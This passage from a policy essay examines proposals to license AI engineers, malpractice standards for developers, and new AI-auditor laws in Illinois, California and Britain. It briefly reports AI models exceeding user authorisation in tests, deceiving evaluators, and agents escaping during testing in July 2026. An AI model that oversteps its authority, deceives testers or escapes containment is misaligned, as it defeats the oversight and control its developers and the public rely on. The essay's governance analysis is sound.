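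These successes were limited. Google could give up one contract without changing its main business, and KAIST gave up little by making its promise. Belfield acknowledged that other campaigns, such as those against technology companies' work for US immigration agencies, had not clearly succeeded. Google also reversed its change in February 2025, when it removed from its principles the promise not to build AI for weapons. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

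Belfield expected researchers' continued power to depend on supply and demand, since universities were training many more people. He also expected it to depend on cohesion, because newcomers might not share the habits of a community that had met at the same small conferences for years. He suggested giving organisers more funding and training. He credited the Future of Life Institute, the Tech Workers Coalition and the Partnership on AI with helping activists, but not ACM or AAAI, although his paper appeared at a conference that the two bodies ran together.

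He did not consider that AI might do the researchers' work. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

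If the figures are roughly right, they weaken one of Belfield's main points. He argued that technology companies could not run on a skeleton crew and depended on skilled staff who were hard to replace. But AI agents keep working when employees walk out. A company whose agents can carry on a quarter of its research would lose less from a strike than it would have in 2018, and the loss would shrink further as that share rose. Futurism has reported that Altman planned to slow hiring at OpenAI, though investors' impatience may explain that just as well as automation does.

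But the share of code a model writes is a poor guide to how replaceable people are. Somebody still has to choose the problem, notice that a result is wrong and decide whether to trust the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. If one researcher can now direct the work of many agents, that researcher's resignation might do the company more harm than before.

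The pauses of 2026 also increased the need for people who can make models safer. Anthropic had to take engineers off its products to do security work, and OpenAI had to examine its research workloads one by one before letting them resume. These specialists could have delayed both companies by threatening to resign together. But they would have to act before their employers automated the work, and OpenAI already expects models to "soon drive most security work".

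Automation may therefore reduce the bargaining power of programmers whose tasks agents can do, while a smaller group of senior researchers and safety specialists keep or increase theirs. The smaller group could organise more easily, but its members would be closer to management and would often own more of the company. Several of the best-known signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were executives, who would be on management's side in any dispute with staff.

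## The proposal to license AI engineers

Senior researchers have less power over a company once it can replace them, and a legal licence could make replacing them harder. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI in 2019. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has since developed the idea into a detailed scheme in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Her scheme mainly controls who may build AI products. It would give engineers much more power over a frontier company if the law also required a licensed engineer to approve each release.

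### Who would need a licence

Sharma starts with the medical AI that developers rushed out during the Covid-19 pandemic. One team built, tested and deployed a system for reading lung scans within four weeks, and reported that 16 hospitals were using it to screen 1,300 patients a day. Researchers who later examined 62 models for diagnosing Covid or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames engineers who either did not know how to build better systems or worked for companies that told them not to.

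Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would create a federal licensing board, and only people with a licence could build commercial AI products. Applicants would need suitable training and proof of competence. Sharma wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics, which very few did when she wrote. She would exempt academic research and open-source work, arguing that a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

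The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Sharma is sure that training a model counts, but leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the finished model does. A flexible definition would let the board keep up with the field. It would also let frontier companies, where the same people often do research and build products, call a training run research until they sold access to the model.

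### Standards, discipline and malpractice

The board and professional associations would write the standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public criticism. She calls the ACM Code and the AI guidance from the US standards agency NIST "threadbare" by comparison. ACM or IEEE could have a substantial role under her scheme, but they would have to write something far more precise than the Code's call for "extraordinary care".

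Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who, for example, failed to check training data for privacy violations. The board would investigate and could fine the engineer or suspend or revoke the licence. Sharma accepts that professions often go easy on their own members and that American medical boards lack the money and staff to monitor doctors properly. She proposes funding the AI board generously, appointing members of the public to it and perhaps letting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce its standards.

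People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineers for malpractice. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can decide that an entire industry's usual practice is careless, but in a malpractice case it has to ask whether the defendant followed the profession's customary practice, as expert witnesses describe it. Sharma presents this "customary care" standard as a benefit to engineers, since it protects careful ones from juries that don't understand the work. She expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give them a financial reason not to push staff to take risks.

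To show how responsibility would work in a large team, Sharma uses the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkways in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change orally, without checking it, and later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this defence and held that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for all of it. The society could only discipline its member, while Missouri's licensing board revoked two engineers' licences. Sharma would apply the society's rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product, making that person responsible for everything from the choice of data to the safety tests.

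### Why a licence could shift power to engineers

Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) calls enforceable standards an engineer's "trump card" on development decisions. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients a day if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, Meta could not make its engineers release the most capable models as open source if the profession decided that doing so was against the public interest.

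She also expects engineers to use their professional duties to share safety information that companies now keep secret. Doctors already do this to some extent. The American Medical Association condemns members who withhold new techniques for personal gain, and American law stops owners of surgical procedure patents from enforcing them against other medical professionals. But a court would have to decide whether a professional duty overrode an AI company's trade secrets, and Congress might need to state explicitly that it does.

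Sharma's claim that licences would help engineers leave and start rival companies is less convincing. Investors may like a licence, but the main obstacle for a new frontier company is money. Sharma cites an estimate that the cost of training a system could rise from $4 million to $500 million within ten years.

The best reason to expect licensing to shift power is that an engineer's duty would continue when she changed jobs. OpenAI can withdraw its staff's permission to pause training, but it could not change a legal duty. If a company dismissed a licensed engineer for refusing to do something dangerous, her replacement would owe the same duty and risk the same penalty. So would the engineers at every American competitor, which would reduce the company's fear that a rival would go ahead instead.

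A licence would also give an engineer's refusal more force than a code of ethics can, because even a manager who doesn't share her values can see why she won't sign something that would make her lose the right to work.

### An engineer refuses to approve a release

Suppose a licensed engineer at a frontier company refuses to approve a new model's release because in tests it repeatedly goes beyond what users have authorised, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

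If no law requires a licensed engineer's approval and she refuses to give it, her manager can ask someone else or release the model without any engineer's approval. She keeps her licence, but the company can dismiss her unless a whistleblower law or her contract protects her. Her refusal might still worry the company's lawyers, because anyone harmed by the model could use it as evidence that the company knew about the danger. That could delay the release, or it could lead managers to stop asking for approval in writing.

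A law that let only licensed people build commercial AI models would help less than one might expect. The licensed engineers finish their work before the release, and an executive then decides to sell the model. To have authority over that decision, the licensing board would have to rule that it was itself engineering.

Suppose the law forbids the release without a licensed engineer's signature. If one engineer refuses to sign, the company can fix the problem or ask another. If the model has clearly failed a written standard, the next engineer has good reason to refuse too. But if competent engineers could disagree, the company will probably find one who honestly thinks the model is safe enough. Sharma's malpractice rule would protect that engineer, because customary care allows for minority opinions that responsible experts support.

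In doubtful cases, the company will probably find an engineer willing to sign. If it employs ten licensed engineers who decide independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of judging the release acceptable, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will sign. If the breach is so plain that each has only a 1 per cent chance of signing, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Real engineers would talk to one another, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why the precision of the standard matters. A clear standard from a professional body would give every engineer in the company the same reason to refuse.

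The law could make it harder for a company to shop around for an engineer who will sign. It could require the company to record each refusal, show that record to the next engineer and send contested cases to the board. The company would also need a way to appeal, since an engineer can be wrong, and one who might be sued for approving a model, but never for blocking one, could refuse too often.

Health care in England already has a limited version of this arrangement. NHS England requires both the manufacturers of health software and the organisations that deploy it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and is accountable for the system's safety documentation, though this accountability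 is weaker than a power to stop a release. The rule still shows that a government can make technology companies use a member of a regulated profession. The government did this without licensing software engineers, by relying on clinicians, who already had a regulator.

### Malpractice without a licence

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks courts could treat software developers as professionals without a licensing law. Choi's *Software as a Profession* (2020) opens with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software pushed two aircraft into dives that killed 346 people. It was hard to judge whether the developers had acted properly, because legal scholars had not agreed on what reasonable care required of them. Courts were still refusing to hold developers to a malpractice standard, and in 2014 a federal court in Minnesota found that programming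 lacked the usual signs of a profession.

Choi considers those signs the wrong test. Courts first applied malpractice law to doctors and lawyers when both had little prestige and loose rules on education, so in his view a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient. He proposes three conditions instead. The work must depend on judgement because its science is inexact, it must carry a serious risk of harm even when people do it well, and society must need it anyway. He thinks software development meets all three.

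Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, was less sure about AI. People who train models choose many settings by trial and error, and even competent work produces harmful results. But they often reuse other people's software and data, and they can measure a model's errors more easily than those of conventional software. Experts might therefore agree on common standards, and juries could then apply ordinary negligence. He also thought society did not yet depend on AI. For now, he preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law once treated aviation similarly. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, also preferred strict liability in the near term.

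Society's dependence on AI has changed most since 2024. Anthropic, for instance, now uses Claude to write most of its code. If Choi's framework is right, courts may have to reconsider his answer sooner than he expected.

Sharma thinks courts will not apply customary care to AI engineers until there is a licence backed by mandatory standards. The decisions Choi describes support her prediction, though he may still be right about what courts ought to do. If courts did apply customary care, ACM's guidance could help decide a case, provided engineers generally followed it. Under strict liability, a company would be liable even if it had followed the guidance exactly, so the law would put pressure on the company without giving ACM any role.

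Who may sue is another open question. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) explains that tort law does not generally make developers compensate people for economic losses caused by bad code. Musser would apply malpractice-like standards to software development but let only people with a close, nearly contractual relationship to the developer recover their losses. Sharma wants engineers to be liable to third parties as well. If a criminal used a frontier model to break into the computers of a hospital that had no relationship with the model's developer, the hospital would probably have a claim only under Sharma's approach, and it would still have to prove that the engineers' carelessness caused the attack.

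### Whether there are standards to license against

In 1999 ACM objected that nobody knew how to test for safe software, and that objection applies at least as strongly to AI. Sharma replies that medicine and law also depend on judgement, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A profession can begin by banning the worst practices. She complains that people without a basic grasp of statistics are building models, and an exam could test that knowledge. In an interview published by Fordham University, she added that a professional standard can accommodate several schools of thought if other experts support each one with scientific evidence.

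This reply works well for products like the Covid tools, where reviewers could find elementary mistakes. It is weaker for frontier models, whose developers make few elementary mistakes and disagree about harder questions, such as how much deception in testing should stop a release. OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute ran different tests on Astra and got very different impressions of it. Choi points out that AI testing is still immature and that models often do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

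Sharma distrusts government regulation partly because it can't keep up with the science, but her own proposal has a similar problem. The psychiatric manual she admires took six years to produce, while frontier companies release new models every few months. A board could publish short rules and update them often, but then its standards would look less like the manual and more like the companies' own safety frameworks.

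### Whether a few employers would control the board

Sharma takes seriously the usual criticism of licensing, that professionals who control their own board can keep newcomers out and charge higher fees. She would appoint as many board members from outside the occupation as from within it, and she expects the FTC to use antitrust law against boards that exclude competitors. She also notes that critics of licensing generally accept it for services whose quality customers can't judge.

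These safeguards are meant to stop a profession from serving its own interests, but in frontier AI the greater danger is that it would serve its employers' interests. Choi observed that only a handful of organisations had enough computing power to build the most advanced models, so the people who best understand those models work for a few companies. They often own shares in these companies and are bound by confidentiality agreements. An expert board might resemble the NeurIPS board, most of whose members work for companies.

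Sharma's evidence against government regulation also weakens her own proposal. She reports that about half as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into universities in 2011, while more than twice as many did in 2021. She concludes that governments will struggle to find independent experts, but her licensing board would have to recruit from the same people. The board could exclude current employees of frontier companies and lose their recent knowledge, or it could pay former employees well and bar them from going back for several years. Hiring former employees seems better, though the board would have to compete with salaries that she says reach the high six figures.

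Choi raises a more basic doubt about whether society should trust an occupation to govern itself when its most prominent members don't believe self-governance can work. Many leaders in AI have warned that it could threaten human survival and have called for others to control it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 also asked a government for help.

### Whether the work would move abroad

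In *Licensing AI Engineers*, a post on his widely read security blog, Schneier (2024) linked to Sharma's article. Readers asked what would happen if other countries did not require a licence. One said anyone could download a model made elsewhere and run it. Another argued that if AI endangered all of humanity, a national licence would do almost nothing about it.

Whether a company could avoid a licensing law by moving work abroad depends on what the law restricts. If it allowed only licensed people to train models, a company could move its training teams to London or Toronto and sell the finished model to Americans. If it required a licensed engineer's signature on models sold in the United States, the company could avoid it only by giving up its American customers, which few could afford to do. Car makers face a similar choice in countries with their own safety rules.

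A signature rule would still miss models that foreign developers publish free of charge. It would also miss a company's most capable model if the company kept it for its own research, as frontier companies increasingly do with their newest systems. Sharma told Fordham University that she would accept fewer products on the market as long as research stayed free. That trade-off is reasonable for a faulty medical tool, which harms nobody until a hospital uses it, but poor for agents that can escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, before the company had released the models involved.

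### What a licence certifies when AI writes the code

Licensing laws assume that the licensed person did the work or supervised people who did. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI undermines this assumption in every profession. A doctor must still sign the prescription and an engineer the bridge design, but software increasingly produces the diagnosis or the calculations. He thinks licensing cannot express what a credential means when the substance of the work did not come from its holder.

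In frontier development, an engineer who signs off a model can't have read most of the code, and training produces the model's internal settings automatically. AI systems may also have run many of the tests. A law that let only licensed people "build" AI would be hard to apply to a team that mostly directs AI agents, and a company could claim that its unlicensed staff were only giving instructions.

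The Hyatt Regency rule is a partial answer. The engineer who sealed the hotel's design was held responsible for work he had not done himself, and an AI engineer could take responsibility for a release on the same basis. Her signature would mean that she had examined adequate evidence and accepted responsibility for the decision. The licensing exam would have to test whether she could spot a weak evaluation or a misleading result, and would have less reason to test programming.

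As alternatives, Lovén suggests a credential for one way of working with AI, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft, or having auditors certify the whole process. He also suggests making whoever signs strictly liable for the AI's output. For a frontier model, this would be a mistake unless the company covered the engineer's liability. No individual could pay for the billion-dollar accidents that SB 53 is meant to prevent, or easily insure against them. A sensible engineer would refuse to sign, and the company would end up hiring people reckless enough to accept.

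### Whether legislatures have taken it up

Sharma's scheme can't begin without legislation. Its clearest appearance before a legislature so far was in September 2024, when David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, briefly mentioned her article in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It is unclear whether any legislator has since drafted a bill based on the scheme. When Sharma published the shorter version in 2023, American regulators were discussing licences for AI companies, and SB 53 later imposed its duties on companies as well.

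Schneier wrote of licensing that he could "see the appeal, but it never seemed feasible", and doubted that it was feasible in 2024. He did not explain why, but the history of licensing software engineers gives good grounds for his doubt. Computing also has little tradition of this kind of regulation. *Is Computer Science a Profession?*, published in Communications of the ACM, lists common features of professions, including self-regulation, required training and licensing, and finds that computing has adopted none of them as established practice. Robin Hill, the computer scientist who wrote it, still thinks the field should address its professional status for the sake of public safety.

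Sharma expects engineers to resist licensing at first. She says American doctors lobbied against it until patients began to sue them in large numbers, and then campaigned for it. She thinks a wave of lawsuits over AI could have the same effect. But those patients sued the doctors themselves, while people harmed by AI mostly sue the company. Engineers have little reason to ask for the protection of a licence unless courts or legislatures make them personally liable.

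## New rules for AI auditors in Britain, California and Illinois

No legislature appears to have adopted Sharma's plan to license the people who build AI, but two states passed laws in 2026 on checking their work. Illinois requires large frontier developers to let an outsider check their work, and California controls who may audit AI systems under state law. Britain has begun to build a profession of AI assurance, led by BCS, but no company has to use it. Financial auditing is a useful comparison because governments have long required audits of company accounts and regulated the auditors.

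### How financial auditing works

In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares must publish annual accounts audited by an independent accountant. The accountant needs a licence from a state board, which can revoke it. The audit firm must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects firms' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts.

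Together these rules give an auditor some power over a client, because the company needs a licensed auditor's signature and any replacement risks the same penalties. Companies still put pressure on their auditors and sometimes get their way, as Enron did. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and once they do, they will need to have their accounts audited under these rules.

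Professional bodies play a large part in regulating accountants and auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes a code of conduct for accountants and their licensing exam. In Britain, where the law requires most large companies to have an audit, bodies such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) register and discipline audit firms under the supervision of a separate regulator. A firm that ICAEW strikes off its audit register can't sign company audits unless another recognised body accepts it. BCS has no comparable power over anyone who works on AI.

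Legislatures gave the accountants' bodies these powers and can take them back. The AICPA used to write the auditing standards for listed American companies, but after the Enron scandal, Congress gave that job to the PCAOB.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The UK government set out its approach in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. Independent firms that check other companies' systems were only a small part of the market, and their customers had little way of judging their quality. Some organisations already offered certificates in AI assurance, but UKAS, the national accreditation service, had accredited none of them. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that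 could cause harm.

It considered three ways to raise quality: certifying the people who do the work, certifying their processes, or accrediting their firms. Certifying processes could be slow and expensive. In a similar scheme for cybersecurity products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not apply because of the cost. Certification might also entrench a method while experts were still working out the best one. Accrediting firms would be difficult because they offer such different services.

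The government therefore chose to start with people, and suggested that auditors could be the first to have a professional certificate because auditing was more mature than other kinds of assurance. But it thought setting up a regulated industry body immediately might be "premature", because the profession first needed an agreed set of skills and suitable training.

A consortium led by BCS is now doing that preparatory work. The government launched it in June 2026, nine months after publishing the roadmap. The trade association techUK, whose members include technology companies, runs its industry advisory group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who work in assurance. It also has to work out what information assurance workers need from the companies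 they check. Certification or registration would come later.

The consortium doesn't appear to have published the code or the skills framework yet. techUK's *One year on* describes an event for the roadmap's first anniversary, with a programme that included news of "progress" on the code and a discussion of the "emerging" skills framework. That is understandable for a group a few months old. A more serious limitation is that the code will be voluntary, and nothing in the roadmap would require a company to have its AI audited.

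Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, argued for faster progress at a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September 2026. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported her speech on the Scottish technology site FutureScot. Citing the Hugging Face incident, Logan said that AI assurance had reached the point at which societies build standards and independent scrutiny around other important work. She said that doctors, lawyers, architects and engineers have qualifications, codes and oversight because people learned, "sometimes painfully", what happens without them. Boards wanted to know whether the AI they were buying was safe, she said, and businesses wanted to know whether they could trust suppliers' claims.

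Logan also described a new survey of BCS members. Thirty-five per cent called AI the biggest skills gap, and four in five wanted recognised ethical training or certification. The survey suggests that some members would buy a BCS certificate, but it doesn't show whether frontier companies would want one.

Logan thinks professionalism begins "when ethical behavior is not optional". This is a good test, and the consortium's voluntary code would fail it. Doctors can't opt out of their regulator's standards because the law would stop them from practising. Logan's comparison therefore supports a law more than it supports the consortium's present task, although a legislature could write such a law more easily if a code and an agreed set of skills already existed.

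In its policy recommendations for responsible AI, BCS goes further and asks the government to require AI practitioners to register with a professional body, ideally as chartered professionals. In a BCS survey reported by the Engineering Council, 82 per cent of respondents thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards, but only half thought that an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for upholding those standards. BCS has expertise in this area, but it would also gain members and fees from compulsory registration.

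One BCS proposal would need no new law. It would make professional registration a requirement for technology jobs in the public sector, where the government is the employer and can set its own terms. The government could go further and buy AI only from companies whose systems a registered auditor had checked. A frontier company that wanted public contracts would then have a commercial reason to care about the register, though it could still refuse the audit and sell to other customers.

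### What a title can and cannot do

Britain already has a way to create titles for new specialisms. In 2026 the Engineering Council licensed the Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec) to assess its members for registration as Chartered Engineers or Incorporated Engineers, titles that rest on a national standard of competence. CIISec was the first body dedicated to cybersecurity to get such a licence, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. The UK Cyber Security Council, which the government used as an example in its roadmap, separately registers people in particular branches of security.

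The word "licence" is misleading here, because CIISec's licence allows it to assess engineers but does not restrict who may work in cybersecurity. A bank can still hire a security specialist who has no title, and a specialist who loses the title can keep working there. Employers who struggle to judge technical skill may find the title very useful, and it may well improve standards among people who want it.

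An AI auditor's title would work in the same way. If the consortium eventually created one, OpenAI could still hire an auditor who had never applied for it without breaking any rule. It could also decide to have no audit, and nobody with the title could do anything about it.

### The duty to be audited in Illinois

Illinois began by requiring large AI developers to have independent audits. Its bill, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither required an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm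 Skadden.

The law covers the same large frontier developers as California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. If the company skipped a test that its framework promised before each release, the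 auditor should report that.

The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework was strict enough or the model is safe. This makes the job feasible, since an auditor can compare a company's promises with its records even when experts disagree about safety. It also means a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

Many kinds of organisation could be the auditor. The law requires "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It doesn't require a licence, an exam or membership of a professional body. An accounting firm that had hired a few specialists might qualify, and so might a research organisation such as METR.

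The independence rules bar the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the company from making payment depend on the audit's result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest and describe the methods.

The law sets no penalty for an auditor who breaks these rules or does a poor job. The state attorney general can seek fines only from the developer, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have an audit. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, and would be trivial for Google. A careless auditor might lose clients or face a lawsuit under other laws, but this law doesn't let the attorney general stop it from auditing again.

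A critical report can still hurt the company. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company also violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. An auditor who reported that a company had skipped a promised test would therefore give the attorney general a reason to investigate and perhaps sue.

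The attorney general might not see the full report, however. Companies may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, even when officials ask for access. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information.

A company can also release a model before the year's audit is complete, or after a bad one. From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact details. If the legislature had also required the statement to include a satisfactory audit, the auditor's signature would have mattered far more.

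### The register of auditors in California

California focused on auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without being on it (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The law defines an AI auditor as any individual or firm that checks AI for someone else. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

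Like a medical licence, this restricts who may practise, but it is much easier to satisfy. Applicants pay a fee and supply their contact details, any certificates they hold, a description of their services and a written procedure that refers to any standards they apply. There is no exam or minimum qualification. The agency's website must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

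Once registered, an auditor has to follow fairly detailed rules. These include:

- having no financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- never auditing work that it designed, developed or operated for the client
- keeping staff off an audit if they held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months
- keeping its evidence for at least ten years.

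The audit team must have the necessary skills between them, and no member may look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped this. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the company days after signing a favourable report, provided that they had not discussed it beforehand.

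Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate and, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, remove it from the register. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. Removal ends the auditor's right to do covered audits. The consortium in Britain could not take away that right unless Parliament gave it or a successor the power.

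AB 1405 gives a role to one professional body, the accountants' AICPA. Licensed accountants satisfy the bill's rules on independence and report contents if they follow state accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards, which govern how accountants vouch for information other than financial statements. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy to investigate. No computing body's code has this status. The state could rely on accountants because they had a licence, detailed standards and a regulator that could take complaints, just as NHS England relies on registered clinicians to oversee the safety of health software.

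California's second law, SB 813, is optional. The agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization", a status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and aren't controlled by the companies they assess. The auditors may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

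The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's status. It must consider, among other things, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. An organisation that lost the status could still do audits if it remained on the AB 1405 register, so the SB 813 status works more like a protected title than a licence.

The law states that no company has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A company might still choose an audit for legal protection. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

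An earlier version of SB 813 provided for "advanced safety standards" published by the state, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed those standards, along with minimum compliance standards and a proposed state commission. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the changes but still thought the bill premature.

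SB 813's list of groups for the agency to consult does not include professional bodies, although the agency can add any others it considers relevant. The list does include standards-setting organisations, so IEEE could take part as one. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which guarantees places for frontier company staff but not for ACM.

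### What is missing

| System | Must the company have an audit? | Who may do it? | Who can act against a bad auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of listed US companies | Yes, every year | Licensed accountants in registered firms | State boards and the PCAOB |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer | Any competent third party | No one under this law |
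| California, AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors, from 2029 | The Government Operations Agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
| California, SB 813 | No | Any auditor, with an optional status for experts | The agency can withdraw the status |
| Britain's plan | No | Anyone | No one yet |

Illinois requires audits but doesn't regulate the auditors. California regulates auditors under AB 1405, but SB 53 doesn't require frontier companies to have an independent audit, so at present registered auditors would have little compulsory work at those companies. A firm in San Francisco that checked OpenAI's compliance with the Illinois law would probably not have to register, because "state law" in AB 1405 presumably means California's.

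A state that copied both laws would have most of the parts of financial auditing but would lack a regulator like the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms without waiting for a complaint. AB 1405 lets California's agency investigate when it receives a report of misconduct. The auditor's staff and the audited company are best placed to make such a report. The law protects the staff from retaliation, but the company is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient.

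AI audits also have less commercial pressure behind them than financial audits, a difference that is harder for a legislature to remove. At a hearing on AB 1405, the chief executive of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements", according to the civic news site Citizen Portal. That is largely because investors and lenders want to know whether they will get their money back. The people most at risk from a frontier model may have no dealings with its developer, so they can't withhold money or custom when an audit goes badly. More of the pressure has to come from the law, and the White House accord's promise of an outside auditor doesn't provide it because nobody can enforce the accord.

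### Paying for auditors and finding them

The laws let companies choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who depends on a client has a reason to please it. Enron's auditor earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, which has only a few companies to audit, while accounting firms have thousands of listed companies to approach. An auditor that specialised in frontier models might lose a large part of its income if it lost Google.

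Supporters can reply that both states' laws on fees forbid payment that depends on the result, and that almost every private auditing system has the same weakness. Financial audits remain useful despite it. But the accounting profession uses licences and inspections to offset the client's influence, and Illinois has neither for AI auditors. A company there can also change its auditor every year without giving a reason.

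Illinois charges large frontier developers a fee that divides the cost of administering the Act among them. The state could pay for the audits in the same way and choose the auditors itself, so that no auditor would risk losing a client by criticising it. Companies would object to the loss of control, and the state would need staff who could judge an auditor's competence.

Qualified people are also scarce. British assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find staff who combined knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and standards. Most people with direct experience of frontier models work for the companies that the auditors would examine. Under California's rules, a researcher who left Anthropic would have to wait 12 months before auditing the work she had been responsible for, but she could audit OpenAI immediately if she had no remaining interest that affected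 her independence.

The IAPP, an international association for privacy professionals, argues that legal duties can make a profession grow. It says it was unprepared for the growth in demand after regulators began requiring organisations to appoint qualified privacy staff, as the European Union's data protection law did. This is a good precedent, although the IAPP trains and certifies such staff and so benefits from these laws. It also reports a continuing worldwide shortage of privacy staff, probably in the tens of thousands.

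Auditing frontier AI companies should need far fewer people, since Illinois's law covers only the largest developers and each needs one audit a year. Companies and auditors have almost 18 months between the signing of the law and the first audits. A few good teams might be enough at the start, but hiring them would mean competing with frontier companies' salaries, as it would for Sharma's licensing board.

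### What auditors can see and what they can check it against

Auditors also need access to information inside the company, and British firms identified lack of access as a barrier. The government gave several reasons, including commercial secrecy, pressure to release products and companies' ignorance of their own risks. Some companies may also worry that sharing too much will make their systems less secure. The consortium's map of what auditors need could help with honest misunderstandings, but it won't make a company disclose what it wants to hide.

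Illinois gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copies. These are sensible precautions against hackers, but a company could also use them to slow an auditor down. The law does not list refusing access as a separate violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an obstructed audit didn't count as an audit.

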